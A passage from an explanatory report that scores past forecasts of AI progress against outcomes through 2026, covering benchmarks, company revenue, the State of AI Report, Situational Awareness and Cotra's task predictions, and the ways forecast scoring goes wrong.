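| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

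The forecasters were too optimistic about one benchmark, too pessimistic about two and almost exactly right about the others. Their biggest error was on revenue, which they forecast at about half the actual figure. This was partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even if they had started from the correct December figure of $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, the top of the range many of them had in mind, they would have forecast only $19 billion.

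Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings were raised, so the forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26. Always answering 50 percent would have scored slightly better, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

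Most forecasts from later in 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company heads, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

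AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027, so that forecast scores 0.86, close to the worst possible score.

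The *State of AI Report* has the longest record. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial successes count half. The *State of AI Report* argues that its record is better than it looks because most of the events were unlikely in advance. Readers can't check this, because the predictions never included probabilities. A 48 percent success rate would be excellent if each event had a 20 percent chance, but poor if each had a 70 percent chance.

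The scores by subject are more useful here. Through the 2024 edition, predictions about products, adoption and company behavior scored 75 percent, those about hardware 44 percent, and those about investment 38 percent. With only four to ten predictions per subject, a couple of different outcomes could change the order. Still, most misses were judged to be errors of timing, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of chips and construction.

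*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made several predictions for 2026 to 2029. In a scorecard from the essay's second anniversary, a grader judged three of eight predictions on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in computing and better algorithms, and huge investment. The prediction that freely available models would fade was judged wrong because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind. Two predictions were still open, including human-level AI by 2027, and two weren't due yet. The grader also wrote down what would reverse each verdict. A gap of more than 18 months for two generations in a row would reverse the one on freely available models.

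A verdict on a forecast can go out of date within months, as happened with the essay's revenue prediction. The essay suggested $100 billion a year by mid-2026. An earlier scorecard in March called this the essay's clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was then $60 billion. Four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, which made the prediction nearly right if it referred to the whole industry, though still wrong if it referred to one company.

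In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields and estimated the chance that AI could do each one by the end of the year. The estimates were about 80 percent for the easier tasks and about 20 percent for the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's newsletter, gives the status of these predictions on August 13.

| Field | Easier task (80 percent) | Harder task (20 percent) |
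|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at a newer game: not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a short film of festival standard: not yet, but possible |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an acclaimed one: not yet |
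| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. At almost the same time, the AI Futures Project found that progress was 10 to 30 percent slower than in *AI 2027*. Both findings can be true because *AI 2027* had assumed much faster progress than Cotra did.

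The wedding is the item most relevant to business software. It involves negotiating with suppliers, tracking changes over months and satisfying people who disagree. Cotra expects AI's weak reliability and judgment to matter most in such projects. Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, was furthest ahead.

If all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones happen by the end of the year, Cotra's average Brier score will be 0.04. That is better than the 0.16 a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect, and would suggest that the probabilities were too cautious. But if the tasks are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an 11 percent chance of such a result. A single disputed verdict can also more than double the score, which rises to 0.10 if the mathematics paper counts as done.

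### How scoring goes wrong

The same few problems recur in all these records, and each could affect the three developments.

| Problem | Consumer apps | Business software | Multi-data-center training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated measure | Nearly everyone online tells surveys that they use AI | Leading models pass almost every test on an app-building benchmark | All developers report chips busy 97 percent of the time |
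| Secrecy | Companies don't publish how many purchases agents complete | Homemade tools replace subscriptions without appearing in any count | A developer trains across distant sites and never discloses it |
| Shifting definition | OpenAI reports users of all its products instead of ChatGPT's | Suppliers relabel older automation as agents | One source counts neighboring buildings as one data center, another as several |
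| Early declaration | A company launches a shopping agent and the press calls it mainstream | A clone does well in a demonstration but damages real documents | A company connects two sites and observers assume it has trained a model across them |
| Letter without spirit | A search engine runs an agent for every query, so a billion people "use" one | A hundred companies pay a dollar a year for a simple AI-built form | The second site does 1 percent of the computing |

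Once scores approach a benchmark's maximum, it can hardly distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had already reached 94 percent by September 2026. Forecasters also overlook ceilings. In the AI Digest survey, some forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the highest score theoretically possible. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 percent, although only 87 percent of its problems had ever been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's tests. Questions about the length of a project or the number of paying customers have no such ceiling.

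Secrecy biases scores in favor of forecasters who predict "no". In February, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it couldn't rule one out. If a company completes a run in secret and the question resolves as "no" at its deadline, forecasters who correctly predicted the run get a bad score. Judges can reduce this bias by accepting late evidence or an independent estimate, and by leaving the question unresolved if they have neither.

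Definitions can change while a question is open. AI Digest voided its question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. People can also misunderstand how a question resolves, even when it hasn't changed. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its expert panel after a reader noticed that the institute had misinterpreted a question in which panelists predicted other people's judgments rather than the events themselves.

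People also declare predictions right or wrong too soon. Cotra announced online in the summer that the prediction about a mathematics paper had failed, then reconsidered when readers objected that AI could find proofs but not explain them well enough to write the paper. The *State of AI Report* predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model and counted the prediction as a miss a year later, but it subsequently came true. Scoring it as a miss was correct because the prediction had a deadline, but the miss didn't show that such a run was unlikely. Judges should wait for the deadline when a result can be reversed, since a product with 100 customers in June may have 40 in December, but they don't need to wait once a training run is finished.

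Forecasts are hardest to score when their wording doesn't match what the forecaster meant. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction platforms constantly trip up their users by "gaming resolution criteria". Longer rules prevent some of this but also create new loopholes. Cotra's mathematics prediction had the opposite problem. By August, AI had done what Cotra had in mind by settling more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but it could not necessarily write the paper. Cotra judged the prediction beaten in spirit and ambiguous by its wording, and reported both. No short rule can capture the meaning of "complete business software", so forecasters could likewise ask two questions from the start, one that anyone can settle from published figures and one for a panel of people who buy and run such software.
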